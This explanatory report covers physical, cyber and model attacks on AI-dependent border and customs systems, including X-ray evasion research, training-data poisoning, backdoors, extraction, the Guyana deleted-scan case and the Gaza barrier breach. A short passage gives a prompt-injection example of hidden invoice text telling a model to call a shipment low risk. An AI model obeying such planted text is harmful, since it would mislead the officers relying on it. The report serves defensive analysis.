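# Physical and cyber attacks on the infrastructure behind AI at borders and customs sites

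## What AI do border and customs sites use, and what does it depend on?

Border and customs agencies decide which people and goods may enter or leave a country. Their officers work at ports of entry (airports, seaports, and road and rail crossings) and patrol the land and water in between. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software trained on examples to recognise patterns, such as a match between two photographs of the same face or the shape of a person walking through scrub at night.

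Software of this kind cannot work without a good deal of ordinary equipment. A face-matching model, for example, needs a camera, electricity, a network, a database of photographs and people to keep them all running. An infrastructure attack targets the sensors, computers, power, networks, databases, buildings or suppliers that the model depends on. A model attack instead exploits the model's learned behaviour, for example through a doctored image.

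Much of the public information is about US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviews DHS's largest purchases every year. The other major example is the European Union's Entry/Exit System, a shared record of non-EU travellers.

### The main uses

Face matching starts with a camera at a gate, a boarding door or a cruise terminal. Software converts the traveller's face to a string of numbers and compares it with the numbers from a stored photograph. If the two are close enough, the system reports a match and the officer can move on to questions about the journey. Otherwise, the officer compares the face and passport by eye. CBP's system uses photographs from DHS databases. According to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), CBP deployed it for air travel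 in 2021 and for cruise ships in 2025, with cameras that airlines and cruise lines, not CBP, own and operate. Face matching is harder for people in cars because the cameras must pick out faces inside moving vehicles and from odd angles, and CBP has not yet set dates for that stage. In Europe, the check also includes fingerprints. The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud, security risks* describes a case in Romania where the comparison revealed that a person whom member states had already turned away three times was using two identities.

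Automated reading of X-ray images is often described before it is in use. The software analyses a scan of a vehicle or container and flags any part that looks unusual, and an officer then decides whether to search. DHS (2023) told Congress that AI models would provide "a comprehensive first-line review" of such scans. CBP awarded three contracts for algorithms that year. FedScoop, a government technology news site, reported that the agency would offer developers about a million vehicle images, and that one planned algorithm would detect whether a trailer was empty. Officials then judged the technology too immature and removed it from the programme that links CBP's scanners; GAO's 2026 assessment lists it as a demonstration. MeriTalk's *CBP seeks AI ML tools to speed border image analysis* reported that CBP issued a new request for information to industry on 30 April 2026. For now, officers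 seem to read most of the images from US vehicle scanners themselves.

Number-plate recognition is simpler. A camera photographs the plate, and software reads the letters and digits and checks them against a list of vehicles of interest. If there is a match, the system alerts an officer, who can stop the car. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another DHS agency, lists a plate-reading tool among its AI uses. In July 2026 it moved the tool back to pilot status without explanation, although DHS had said the tool had been operating since September 2025, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

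Surveillance towers have cameras and radar for monitoring the border between crossings. On autonomous towers, software detects movement and classifies what is moving. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a CBP system that distinguishes people, animals and vehicles. A Border Patrol agent reviews the detection and decides whether to send a patrol. GAO counts 803 towers (830 elsewhere in the same assessment), only some of which are autonomous. CBP plans about 2,300 by March 2034, all with autonomous functions.

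Risk scoring happens before shipments or travellers arrive. It uses cargo manifests, law-enforcement intelligence and the results of past inspections to select those that deserve a closer look. Officers research these cases further and may order an inspection on arrival. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, the CBP official Sabatino (2026) told Congress that the agency's Automated Targeting System does this for cargo, but did not specify whether it selects shipments using a trained model, rules written by officers, or both.

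Much of the equipment at borders and customs sites is not AI. An X-ray portal produces images, and a list of wanted vehicles is a database that can be searched without a learned model. The Entry/Exit System uses AI to compare faces, but it also records dates of entry and exit, which doesn't require AI. Systems that only supply data still matter because the quality of that data limits how well an AI model can perform. When a scanner without anomaly detection fails, the officer loses an image but no AI system has failed. Accounts of incidents often don't make this distinction.

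### How much of it there is

DHS publishes an inventory of its AI uses, and two figures cited from the 2025 edition are 238 uses across the department and 83 at CBP. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes all 238 as "being deployed", which probably overstates how many are in use. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) divides the active uses into groups of 51, 108 and 46, which total 205, and the Nextgov article also describes the systems as "at various levels of deployment". The 238 appears to include uses that DHS had not yet switched on or had already retired. CBP's 83 is also a total of everything the agency reported, so it cannot be compared directly with the 59 active uses that Immigration Impact, an immigration-policy site, counted at CBP in the 2024 edition.

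DHS has since updated the inventory, retiring four uses, deleting another and changing the status of several more in July 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that DHS did not verify whether it had characterised each use correctly. Each entry covers a purpose rather than a machine, so a tool that helps programmers write code counts as one entry, and a whole line of towers may also count as one.

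CBP had 405 large scanning systems at air, sea and land ports on 2 December 2025, Sabatino testified, and in fiscal year 2025 its officers used such systems on more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles. Most of the systems stand in secondary inspection areas and scan only vehicles and shipments that officers have already picked out. The newer drive-through portals scan traffic before it reaches an officer. GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) found 52 of 153 planned new systems fully operational in February 2025, nearly all of them in front of the booths. At the southwest border, CBP scanned 8 percent of passenger vehicles and 27 percent of commercial ones in fiscal year 2024, so most vehicles crossed without a scan even when every machine worked. CBP's targets for the end of September 2026 are 40 and 70 percent, respectively.

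The Entry/Exit System started on 12 October 2025 and covers 29 countries. The *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026) from eu-LISA, the EU agency for large-scale IT systems, dates full deployment to 10 April 2026. But in September, Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time to implement the Entry-Exit* that nine member states had permission to delay full enforcement. Daily fingerprint checks against EU databases rose from about 17,000 to about 87,000 during the system's first six months, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* (2026). By early December 2026, the system held records of more than 260 million entries and exits and over 94,000 refusals, according to a European Commission spokesperson cited in WAM's *EU border system records more than 94,000 entry refusals* (2026).

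### One truck through an X-ray lane

GAO's 2025 audit describes how a truck passes through one of the newer lanes. CBP has information about the truck before it arrives, including the cargo manifest, and may already have marked the load for inspection. Before reaching the booth, the truck drives through a multi-energy portal, which sends low-energy X-rays through the cab, so the driver can stay seated, and X-rays of varying energy through the trailer. Receivers on the far side measure what gets through, and a computer at the lane assembles the readings into an image. Steel shows up clearly, but drugs and explosives can look faint, so many scanners also collect backscatter, the X-rays that bounce off an object instead of passing through it.

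The image travels over a network to a command centre, where an officer looks for anomalies and sends a decision to a colleague in the booth. The booth officer interviews the driver, examines the documents and checks TECS, CBP's central system for processing travellers. TECS holds "lookouts", flags that CBP staff have placed on people or vehicles linked to known criminals. If the image looked suspicious, the truck goes to secondary inspection. Officers there may bring dogs, feed a tiny camera into the fuel tank, measure the density of tyres and door panels and, if they are still suspicious, unload the trailer or drill into it. The booth officer can still refer a truck with a clean image on other grounds.

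None of these steps requires AI. An anomaly-detection model would analyse the image before it reaches the officer in the command centre, and would depend on the X-ray source, receivers, lane computer and cable that produce and deliver the image. To act on the model's warnings, officers would depend on the link to the booth and on TECS.

Most referrals do not lead to a seizure. Scans in front of the booths led to more than 15,000 referrals of commercial vehicles in fiscal year 2024, while the truck portals contributed to 34 seizures between May 2024 and May 2025. The two periods overlap only partly, but the gap still suggests that officers routinely see innocent anomalies. A strange-looking image would not, by itself, make them suspect tampering.

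### The less visible needs

Some crossings needed new power and data connections, or a building for the officers who read the images, before a scanning portal could work. Newly installed scanners from all four main vendors failed acceptance tests on site because factory testing had not allowed for the heat, sand and wind of the border. Computers also give off heat, so a lane in the desert needs cooling as well as electricity.

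Border and customs systems depend on correct timing. The time of a scan helps match the image to the right truck and manifest. A truck portal can interfere with the radiation monitors beside it, so CBP briefly pauses each device while the other operates. The Entry/Exit System needs correct dates to calculate how long a visitor has stayed.

Software needs regular updates to fix faults, and a change to one device can disrupt a neighbouring one. Products from different vendors may also be incompatible from the start, which is why CBP removed a set of passenger-car portals and undercarriage scanners at Donna, Texas. Repairs depend on contractors and stocks of parts. One vendor took more than three months to fix problems that testing had revealed at a Californian crossing. Officials say the older surveillance towers have improved because of better supplies of spares and new radars, cameras and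 power equipment.

Scanners also depend on officers to read their images. At one crossing, GAO's auditors found truck scanners unused because CBP had not sent the extra staff to do this. As a remedy, CBP is considering regional command centres, which would let the available staff cover more lanes but make those lanes depend more on the network.

### Stand-alone and interconnected equipment

Stand-alone equipment has no connection to a wider network. Many of CBP's older scanners are stand-alone. An officer reads the image on the vendor's own console, and the machine cannot attach the officer's decision to the scan. Interconnected equipment exchanges data with other devices, central databases or its manufacturer, and CBP is moving its scanners towards this model. Its integration programme aims to send images from any portal, in one format, to the CBP cloud (computers in data centres that officers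 reach over a network). It also aims to link the images with manifests, show them on a common viewer and monitor each machine's condition remotely.

Linking scanners across crossings would let one officer read scans from several sites and let a technician spot a failing part remotely. But the crossings would then share a viewer, a data platform and some network links. Engineers call the loss of many devices through something they share a common-cause failure. Stand-alone scanners are much less exposed to it, though they still take in software, parts and technicians from outside.

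Agencies choose separately where the processing happens. A tower that runs its detection model on the mast can keep detecting when its link fails, but its alerts won't reach anyone until the link returns. A face check against a national collection of photographs normally has to reach distant servers, unless the site keeps a local copy of the photographs it expects to need. A distant data centre lets an agency update and protect one model for every site, but an outage there, or in the connection to it, affects every site that has no local substitute.

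### Availability, integrity, confidentiality and risk

Security specialists sort harm to such systems into three categories. One is loss of availability, which means a system doesn't work when people need it. Benedict (2026) told Congress in *Border Security* that CBP wants its large scanners ready for use 95 percent of the time, but that in fiscal year 2024 they averaged 90 percent and only about half of the machines met the target. At that rate, the average scanner is out of service about 36 days a year, not counting preventive maintenance. Outages are therefore common, and an outage alone is poor evidence of an attack.

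Integrity means that data and software are unaltered, so users can rely on them. Records can also be wrong without an attack. Euronews' *Incorrectly flagged as overstaying in Europe?* (2026) warned that errors in the Entry/Exit System could wrongly mark thousands of travellers as overstayers. Such errors are harder to notice than an outage because the system keeps running, and they can be worse for the traveller.

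Confidentiality means that information stays secret. Border databases hold lookouts, inspection plans, and images of faces and fingerprints, which people cannot change after a leak as they would a password. A smuggler who learns which shipments officers plan to open can avoid inspection, even if every scanner works and every record is correct.

Threat, vulnerability and risk also mean different things. A threat is a person or event that could do harm, such as a saboteur, a criminal gang, a heatwave or careless digging. Construction work for new scanners at Columbus, New Mexico, for example, accidentally broke a water line. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit or expose, such as a command centre's reliance on a single data cable. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Laying a second cable by another route doesn't make sabotage or careless digging less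 likely, but it lowers the risk because cutting one cable no longer stops the lane.

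## How does attacking the infrastructure differ from attacking the model?

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) catalogue only attacks that exploit the way AI models learn from data. They consider attacks on the platforms that run a model part of ordinary cybersecurity, so their distinction is nearly the same as the one between model attacks and infrastructure attacks.

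### The main model attacks

Evasion means making a trained model give the wrong answer by changing its input, without changing the model. For example, a traveller might pack small metal shapes beside a knife so that an X-ray detector fails to recognise the knife.

Poisoning happens earlier, usually during training. The attacker adds or changes training examples, or alters the model's parameters, the numbers it learns and uses to make decisions. A contractor who labels scans for a customs agency could mark trailers with hidden compartments as empty, and a model trained on enough of those scans would tend to pass such trailers. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that leaves the model working normally until a chosen pattern appears in the input. It generally takes more access, because the attacker must influence both the training data and the later scan.

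In an extraction attack, someone sends inputs to a model and uses the outputs to work out its parameters or facts about its training data. A smuggling group could send many harmless shipments, note which ones officers inspect, and build a rough copy of the agency's risk-scoring model. The copy would be poor if officers chose many of the inspections themselves.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as white lettering on an invoice that tells it to describe the shipment as low risk. This only works where an agency uses a language model to read documents; a number-plate reader does not follow written instructions. An injection attack, despite the similar name, feeds a model false data, such as a fake camera picture.

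### Six points of comparison

| | Model attack | Infrastructure attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's inputs, answers or training data | A device, cable, account, building or supplier |
| What changes | What the model receives or has learned | The equipment, software or records around it |
| Whether staff notice | Often not, because the system keeps running | Quickly if a machine stops, but perhaps not if a record changes |
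| Sites affected | Potentially every site with the same model | One lane, or every site that shares the damaged part |
| Who repairs it | Usually the model's developer | Technicians, network staff or a utility company |
| Tests that reveal it | Trials with misleading inputs, checks of training data | Site inspections, attempted break-ins, practice outages |

Evasion needs the least access, since anyone may hand over a suitcase at a checkpoint. Attackers usually lack knowledge of the model. They could compensate with repeated attempts, but Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) note in *X-Adv* that inspectors would not let someone send bags through repeatedly to test the system. Poisoning is harder because the attacker must reach the training data, which may take a stolen account or a job with the supplier. Someone who attacks the infrastructure by cutting a power line needs no knowledge of AI.

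Some attacks on a model are as easy to notice as an outage. The NIST catalogue includes inputs that make a model very slow, and poisoning heavy enough to make it useless.

A poisoned model can affect as many sites as a data-centre outage if an agency installs it everywhere. Evasion probably transfers less easily from one site to another. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), which proposes a new X-ray detector, notes that detection is less accurate when images come from different scanners, and a trick tuned to one scanner might also fail on another.

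Attacks on the infrastructure and attacks on the model differ most in repair. Programmers often fix ordinary vulnerabilities with small changes to the code, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) finds that more than a decade of research has brought little progress against misleading images. Some flaws in ordinary computing also lack a general fix. For example, operators manage Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, by blocking known attacks and adding other safeguards. Still, an electrician who restores power to a lane can be confident that it works, while a developer who retrains a detector cannot be nearly as sure that nobody will mislead it again.

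Weaknesses in infrastructure and in models also require different kinds of proof, as *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out. A tester who finds that anyone can access a model's server without a password has shown the fault in one step. To show that a detector is easy to mislead, the tester needs many trials and some comparison bags, because every detector makes mistakes.

Few published tests cover both the infrastructure and the model. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of papers about red teams, groups that attack a system with its owner's permission. None of the 69 papers on cybersecurity teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI teams did, but none reported scanning a network or exploiting ordinary software. Commercial testers may do work they don't publish, but an agency that hires only one kind of team could easily leave either a scanning lane's AI or its network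 and ordinary software untested.

### One missed pistol, four explanations

Suppose a suitcase goes through an X-ray lane at a ferry port, where a model marks suspicious items and an officer also looks at the image. The next day, police find a pistol in the suitcase. The scanner may have been off, or someone may have replaced the suitcase's image with another one. Alternatively, the owner may have packed the suitcase to mislead the model, or the model may have been trained on corrupted data that left it unable to recognise such pistols.

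Investigators would probably start with the scanner's log and power records. If the machine produced no X-rays when the suitcase passed, the model had nothing to analyse. The log may not show why, because sabotage, a fault and a supervisor's decision to clear a queue could all leave the same gap.

A scan image may be missing because someone deleted it, even if the scanner was working. In September 2020, containers of scrap metal left Guyana for Europe, and Belgian authorities found 11.5 tonnes of cocaine in one of them. Guyana's customs staff had scanned that container, but someone had deleted the image. This was an attack on stored records, apparently by insiders, and press reports do not mention AI. In November, Chabrol (2020) reported in *GRA scanner image of suspected cocaine-laden container not recoverable* that attempts to recover the image had failed. Kaieteur News (2020) reported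 that by early December the revenue authority had used specialised equipment to retrieve it, along with about a thousand other deleted images.

Deleting an image required an administrative passcode, but News Room's *Belgian drug bust* (2020) reported that several people had used the same one, so a log entry could identify the account but not the person using it. In late December a minister told reporters, including Kaieteur News, that investigators knew who had deleted the images and when. The Guyana Revenue Authority later fired five scanning specialists for collusion and sharing passwords, according to Stabroek News' *GRA sacks container scanner operators in fallout from cocaine in scrap metal*. The authority now keeps copies of scans at several sites and lets officers from other agencies view them at the same time, so a deletion at one site should be easier to notice and reverse.

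If an image of the suitcase exists, investigators could scan the suitcase again, packed as the police found it, and compare the two images. Different contents would suggest that someone replaced the stored image or accidentally confused two bags. Pictures from a camera beside the lane could help show which happened, as could the raw readings from the X-ray receivers, if the machine keeps them.

Researchers have shown that replacement can work. RadSec's *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner* describes laboratory tests on a machine that US airports used between 2009 and 2013. The team altered the software on the operator's console so that it displayed an "all-clear" image even when the scanner had detected contraband (Patringenaru, 2014, *Researchers Find Security Flaws in Backscatter X-ray Scanners*). A human operator, not an AI model, read those images. A change can also be subtler. *Customs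 X-rays can be manipulated, says BOC official* reports that a Philippine customs official told senators that someone could darken a scan to hide its contents, but not alter the shapes in it.

If the repeat scan doesn't show the pistol either, the owner has beaten the sensor, not the model. The RadSec team did this too, hiding guns and knives so that the operator could not see them.

If both images show the pistol, investigators would suspect the model, because a replaced image would have hidden the pistol from the officer too. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the metal shapes sat beside the prohibited item rather than over it, so a person could in principle still see it. Investigators would check that the lane was running the developer's approved model and then give it the stored image again. If it missed the pistol a second time, they could repack and rescan the suitcase without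 the suspicious objects, then with ordinary metal objects of the same size.

Clutter alone can confuse a detector, so the comparison with ordinary objects matters. In a digital test, Liu and colleagues measured a detector's mean average precision, a score that combines how many items it finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The detector scored 74 percent on normal images, 68 percent with plain metal objects added and 23 percent with specially shaped ones.

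The team then printed 16 shapes in iron, packed them with everyday belongings and made 80 test images with a commercial scanner. One detector scored 91 percent without the shapes and 33 percent with them in the most effective positions. It scored 51 percent after small shifts and rotations, and 76 percent when the team placed the shapes at random. Luggage moves about in transit, so the results for shifted and random positions are probably more realistic. The team could not test the scanner maker's own detection software, which is a trade secret. The team's main measure counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker, even when the model mistook a knife for scissors, an alarm that could still lead to a search.

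Corrupted training data would cause a wider pattern of missed detections. The model would miss similar pistols in other suitcases, however they were packed, while an older version might find them. Investigators might trace the wrong labels to one contributor using training records, but they would still have to rule out honest labelling errors and a recent change of scanner.

A backdoor is harder to identify because the model fails only when a particular object or pattern is present, which looks just like evasion. Testing the same suitcase on an unrelated model could help distinguish the two. The shapes that Liu and colleagues designed using one detector also misled others, whereas a backdoor should mainly affect models trained on the corrupted data. The result would be only a clue, since evasion does not always carry over to other models.

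### Attacks that cross the line

Someone with a stolen administrator's password could replace a model's parameters with altered ones. The NIST definitions class this as model poisoning, even though the weakness was the password. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) says that ordinary hardware and software flaws can give attackers a way to reach the AI, and that weaknesses in the AI can make an ordinary break-in worse. In the laboratory, researchers have also changed parameters by causing faults in computer memory.

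An intruder may be able to learn what the model would reveal without attacking it. *Inside Job*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, describes a hacker who looked up the scanning history of companies that shipped to Rotterdam and learned which companies' containers were rarely scanned. A smuggler could try to learn the same thing by sending test shipments, but reading the records is quicker and gives a clearer answer.

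Protection against one kind of attack may do nothing against the other. A model that misleading images could not fool would still stop in a power cut, and a backup generator would not correct a poisoned model. Chatzis and Stavrou (2022) interviewed six border specialists for *Cyber-threat Landscape of Border Control Infrastructures* and similarly argue that cyber and physical threats are too closely linked to assess in isolation.

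It therefore helps to record how an attacker got in separately from what the attacker changed. After the password theft, changing the password would stop the attacker from using it again but leave the altered model in place. Restoring the model without changing the password would let the attacker alter it again.

### Is AI security a separate discipline?

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring argue for treating AI security as ordinary cybersecurity. They wrote it for CISA, the US agency that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. They describe AI as a type of software and want its developers to start with existing security practices. They accept that misleading inputs differ in practice from familiar software attacks, but an attacker can also change a model's output by taking over the system around it. They therefore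 think AI-specific problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure.

Sinha and colleagues add that attackers look for the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI. The researchers would extend the existing methods for testing systems and reporting flaws, which took decades to develop, instead of building a second set. One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also placed the vulnerability in the AI system as a whole, not in the model.

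The public record at borders gives this side some support. Chatzis and Stavrou list ten border-related cyber incidents from 2015 to 2020, and none of the descriptions mentions an attack on a model's learned behaviour. But the list is short and old, and an agency might mistake a successful evasion for an ordinary missed item.

The case for treating attacks on the model separately rests largely on weaknesses that developers may never be able to remove. David C makes this case for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by making the database treat such text strictly as data. A language model has no equivalent barrier, because it processes both instructions and data as text from which to predict what comes next. David C concludes that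 prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

His argument applies directly only to border systems that read text, but image detectors have a comparable problem because researchers have made little progress against misleading images. Several of his remedies are familiar, such as limiting what the model may do and logging its activity.

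Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, make the broader claim that AI security is "not simply an extension" of traditional cybersecurity, because models have become valuable targets in their own right and AI agents can act on the systems around them. Even so, they want the field to adapt proven methods and develop new ones only where AI creates a new risk. They are mainly concerned with the most advanced general-purpose AI, not scanners or plate readers. Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

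ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity but gives it special attention because AI has "distinct differences" from traditional software. Some laws set separate rules for AI security and general cybersecurity. For most border systems, ordinary cybersecurity seems the better place to start, since a stolen password or a failed network can defeat any model. But ordinary cybersecurity relies heavily on patches, and there may never be a reliable patch for a detector that misreads certain images. An agency with such a detector needs another safeguard, such as an officer who checks the scans the model has cleared.

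How companies classify these weaknesses also affects whether anyone deals with them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares AI vendors' policies for reporting flaws. Some vendors add AI products to their existing programmes. The policies tend to cover AI flaws that break a recognised security rule, and are more likely to exclude those described only as a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. If scanner makers follow the same pattern, a customs officer who finds that packing a suitcase a certain way fools the detector could have trouble getting the maker to treat it as a security flaw.

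## What happens when sensors, power or communications are physically attacked?

A physical attack on a border site can hit the sensors, the power supply, the communications or the room that holds the computers. The target determines what the AI system loses and whether its operators notice.

### What each kind of damage does

A destroyed camera leaves the model with nothing to analyse, and operators notice when the picture disappears. An obstructed camera, or one that someone has turned a few degrees, is more misleading because it still sends a picture. The model correctly finds no people in that picture, so it looks to an operator as though nobody is there.

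A power cut can stop the sensors, the computer and the radio link at once. Batteries or a generator may delay the failure, so a tower could stop transmitting hours after someone damaged its power supply. Cooling and door locks also need electricity, and losing either can cause problems in a building even if its computers still work.

If a tower runs its own model, a communications failure stops its alerts from reaching operators. If the model runs at the command post, the failure cuts off the images it needs. Operators can see that the connection is down, but not whether anyone is crossing near the tower. They may also be unable to send the tower commands, such as to turn a camera.

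An equipment room holds the computers and network hardware for many sensors, so an intruder there can do more damage than a sniper at the fence. Smashed servers are obvious, but the system may keep running normally if the intruder only copies records or attaches a device.

### What the Gaza barrier relied on

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled the Gaza Strip, led an attack on southern Israel that began with an assault on the barrier around Gaza. About 1,200 people died, and the attackers took 251 hostages.

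The barrier combined an underground wall against tunnels with a fence, sensors and armed towers. Rubin and Morris's *How Hamas broke through Israel's border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* describes the towers as partly automated and partly remote-controlled, with cameras and machine guns linked to thermal, optical and radar sensors. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* had already shown in 2016 a camera and a gun on a watch post that soldiers operated from a room a couple of miles away.

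That room was on the Nahal Oz base, less than a kilometre from the fence. In 2023 an all-women unit of lookouts watched live video there in shifts. Observation balloons gave a deeper view into Gaza, but some were already out of service. Israel National News reports an army finding that three of the five worked, while BBC's *Six hours at hands of Hamas* reports that three were not working. The Nahal Oz balloon was broken, and its crew expected it to be repaired the next day.

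The fence itself was weaker than its reputation suggested. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, reports that only 122 million of an estimated 5 billion shekels was spent on the part above ground. A senior officer told N12 that its purpose was to delay attackers by 15 minutes. The Defence Ministry replied that it had built the fence to stop infiltration but not a mass breach with explosives.

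It is unclear how much AI the barrier used. Its promoters had promised autonomous systems and robotics, but officials on the project told N12 that much of this never arrived. One officer said that two robots patrolled when journalists visited and otherwise did nothing. The ministry replied that the sensors had provided early warning and real-time information, but did not describe any autonomous features. "Automation" could also mean an alarm that goes off at any movement, which needs no trained model. The published accounts therefore show that Hamas attacked infrastructure a border AI system would depend on, but not that the cameras or guns it disabled relied on a trained model.

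### How Hamas disabled it

The rockets started at about 6:20 or 6:30 a.m., depending on the account. They sent soldiers into shelter, and the noise of Israel's air defences covered the gunfire of snipers shooting at the cameras. Meanwhile, small drones dropped explosives on the towers. INSS's *Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone* describes some drones that attacked the power supply instead of the electronics, landing with explosives on generators at the foot of communications towers.

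The drones were mostly adapted commercial machines. A Bloomberg report carried by Stars and Stripes puts their price at as little as $6,500 each. Liran Antebi, a drone researcher at INSS, an Israeli security institute, had warned officials about such attacks for years. In interview remarks published by The Jerusalem Post, she said her simulations had left out the observation towers because she hadn't realised they had no protection. A system for taking control of hostile drones was already at the border, but its final tests were still a few days away. An executive at the company that developed it, which has an interest in promoting the system, said it could have been a "game-changer".

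Hamas said it had used 35 Zouari drones, a type it builds itself, and Kaniewski (2023) repeated the figure in *Hamas*. Page (2025), in *Drones and the Hamas-led Attack of 7 October 2023*, explains that Hamas had modified these drones to crash into their targets, but found no independent evidence that they were launched. Ilnai (2025), in *How the Israeli Air Force was caught completely off guard by Hamas*, cites a source familiar with the events who said that Hamas's suicide drones targeted the border defences and caused no significant damage. The cheap quadcopters seem to have mattered far more. Page puts their number at over 100, based on analysed footage, while the Jerusalem Post article with Antebi's remarks says only "dozens".

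Much of that footage came from Hamas, which had good reason to publish only its successful strikes. Page notes that drones appear in the attacks on four of the five military posts that Hamas filmed. Israel Noticias reports that drones neutralised almost every watchtower on the border, but footage of five posts cannot confirm that. The number of holes in the fence is also uncertain. Page lists 14 that researchers confirmed visually, Israel counted about 29, and a retired general told the BBC that there were more than 70.

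### Why the links mattered as much as the cameras

The lookouts at Nahal Oz raised the alarm before they lost their camera images. According to the army inquiry described in Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, one lookout saw the first group of attackers at 6:31, before it reached the fence, and reported it at once. A second reported an explosion at the fence at 6:33, and a third reported another breach at 6:38. By 6:42 their commander had pieced together where both sides were, and the brigade sent its reserves on that basis.

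The BBC reports that at about the same time, a rocket damaged an observation post, and an officer in the control room tried to shoot at the attackers by remote control. The screens then began to go dark as gunmen hit more cameras. The sensors had therefore worked long enough to give a warning, but when the lookouts tried to ask a nearby outpost for mortar fire on the breach, communication problems and fighting at the outpost prevented it.

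Damage to a command centre could disable intact sensors along the border fence. Alon Eviatar, a reserve intelligence officer, told Rubin and Morris that the attackers completely destroyed the communications at the regional command centre near Re'im, including the antennas and the systems that activated the fence sensors. *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023) cites reports that Hamas knew where the communications servers were inside the bases it entered. It also mentions jamming of the headquarters, so radio interference may have added to the physical damage. In the village of Kissufim, gunmen targeted the communications towers first, and the volunteer guards lost their phones, internet and radio and could not call for help.

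A base at Zikim is a useful comparison because it belonged to a separate command centre and kept its communications. Its duty officer reached the brigade commander, who drove there and held the base, though seven soldiers were killed. The bases differed in other ways and faced different attacks, so working radios cannot fully explain why Zikim held.

Pilots also lacked information, even though their aircraft's sensors worked. Ilnai describes pilots who could see armed groups but could not tell whether they were attackers, soldiers or hostages. They normally relied on troops on the ground to identify people, and often there was nobody to ask. For about two hours, the air force's control centre believed it was facing a limited number of infiltrations. Hamas did not cause all of these problems. The night before, when every link was intact, other parts of the military had not told the air force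 about the warning signs they were discussing.

The electricity at Nahal Oz failed at about 11:00. The control room's electric locks opened when they lost power, and Hamas fighters began shooting and throwing grenades inside. This account comes from the BBC, which drew on army briefings to bereaved families and does not say who or what cut the power. Such locks make sense in an ordinary office, where people may need to escape a fire, but here they removed the last barrier between the attackers and the lookouts. The fire that followed killed most of the people sheltering there.

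### Did ignored warnings and thin staffing matter more?

Many Israeli and foreign analysts would rank the drones low among the causes. Lookouts had reported unusual movements near the fence before the attack. An army inquiry found that these reports reached the divisional command, which did not interpret them as preparations for an attack. IDA, a US defence research institute, concludes that many sentries and junior analysts had correctly predicted a large attack and that leaders were responsible for the main failures.

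The army's own findings seem inconsistent. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that the main inquiries found nobody at any level had detected a sign of the attack in advance, but also that there had been at least ten warning signs in two years. Perhaps the first finding refers only to a specific warning for that day. A later review committee came closer to IDA's view. According to Israel National News, it found that units had collected high-quality information that could have prompted an alert if the army had analysed it properly.

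Nahal Oz was thinly staffed, with one sentry guarding the whole base. It had 162 soldiers, about half the weekday number, and 91 of them carried weapons. The regional command's worst-case scenario was about 70 attackers crossing in two places, but around 5,000 came.

The timeline at Nahal Oz supports this explanation. The cameras worked and the lookouts reported the attackers within minutes, but the base still fell. Better-protected cameras would have let the lookouts watch for longer, but would not have put more soldiers at the gate. Carchidi argues on similar grounds that the technology did what its designers intended, and that the error was in human strategy, including the lack of backups.

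But the staffing and the technology were connected, because the inquiries found that confidence in the barrier had led the army to station fewer troops behind it. With fewer people close enough to see a breach themselves, the army depended more on each camera and radio link. Warnings and staffing probably explain better than the broken links why so many attackers got through, but the broken links help explain why commanders took hours to grasp what was happening. Page advises improving the defences against drones while relying less on high technology.

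### The US cameras that nobody attacked

A border agency can lose a large share of its cameras through maintenance failures alone. In October 2024, NBC News reported on an internal US Border Patrol memo, and according to KYMA's *30% of U.S. border cameras are broken, according to a memo*, roughly 150 of 500 cameras on surveillance towers along the southern border were not working. The memo blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which maintained the equipment and had struggled to meet the Border Patrol's needs. Nothing in the reporting suggests sabotage.

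Soon afterwards, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) reported a higher figure in a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Several sources had told the committee that more than 66 percent of the cameras were broken, with some towers out of service for more than a year. The two percentages may not conflict, because the committee's applies only to an upgraded version of the camera system. But its sources were anonymous, and the Republican members who signed the letter, three weeks before an election, also used it to criticize the administration's whole border policy. They also raised a concern about the vetting of repair contractors.

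The House Committee on Homeland Security asked the Department of Homeland Security for daily reports on which towers were working, then issued a subpoena because it considered the department's answer insufficient (*Chairman Green Subpoenas DHS Secretary Mayorkas Over Failure to Produce Documents*, 2024). Such reports would help Congress measure the problem, but smugglers who obtained them could exploit the gaps without damaging anything.

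EFF (2024), a digital-rights group, argued that the memo on the towers repeated what earlier reviews had shown and should not have surprised Congress.

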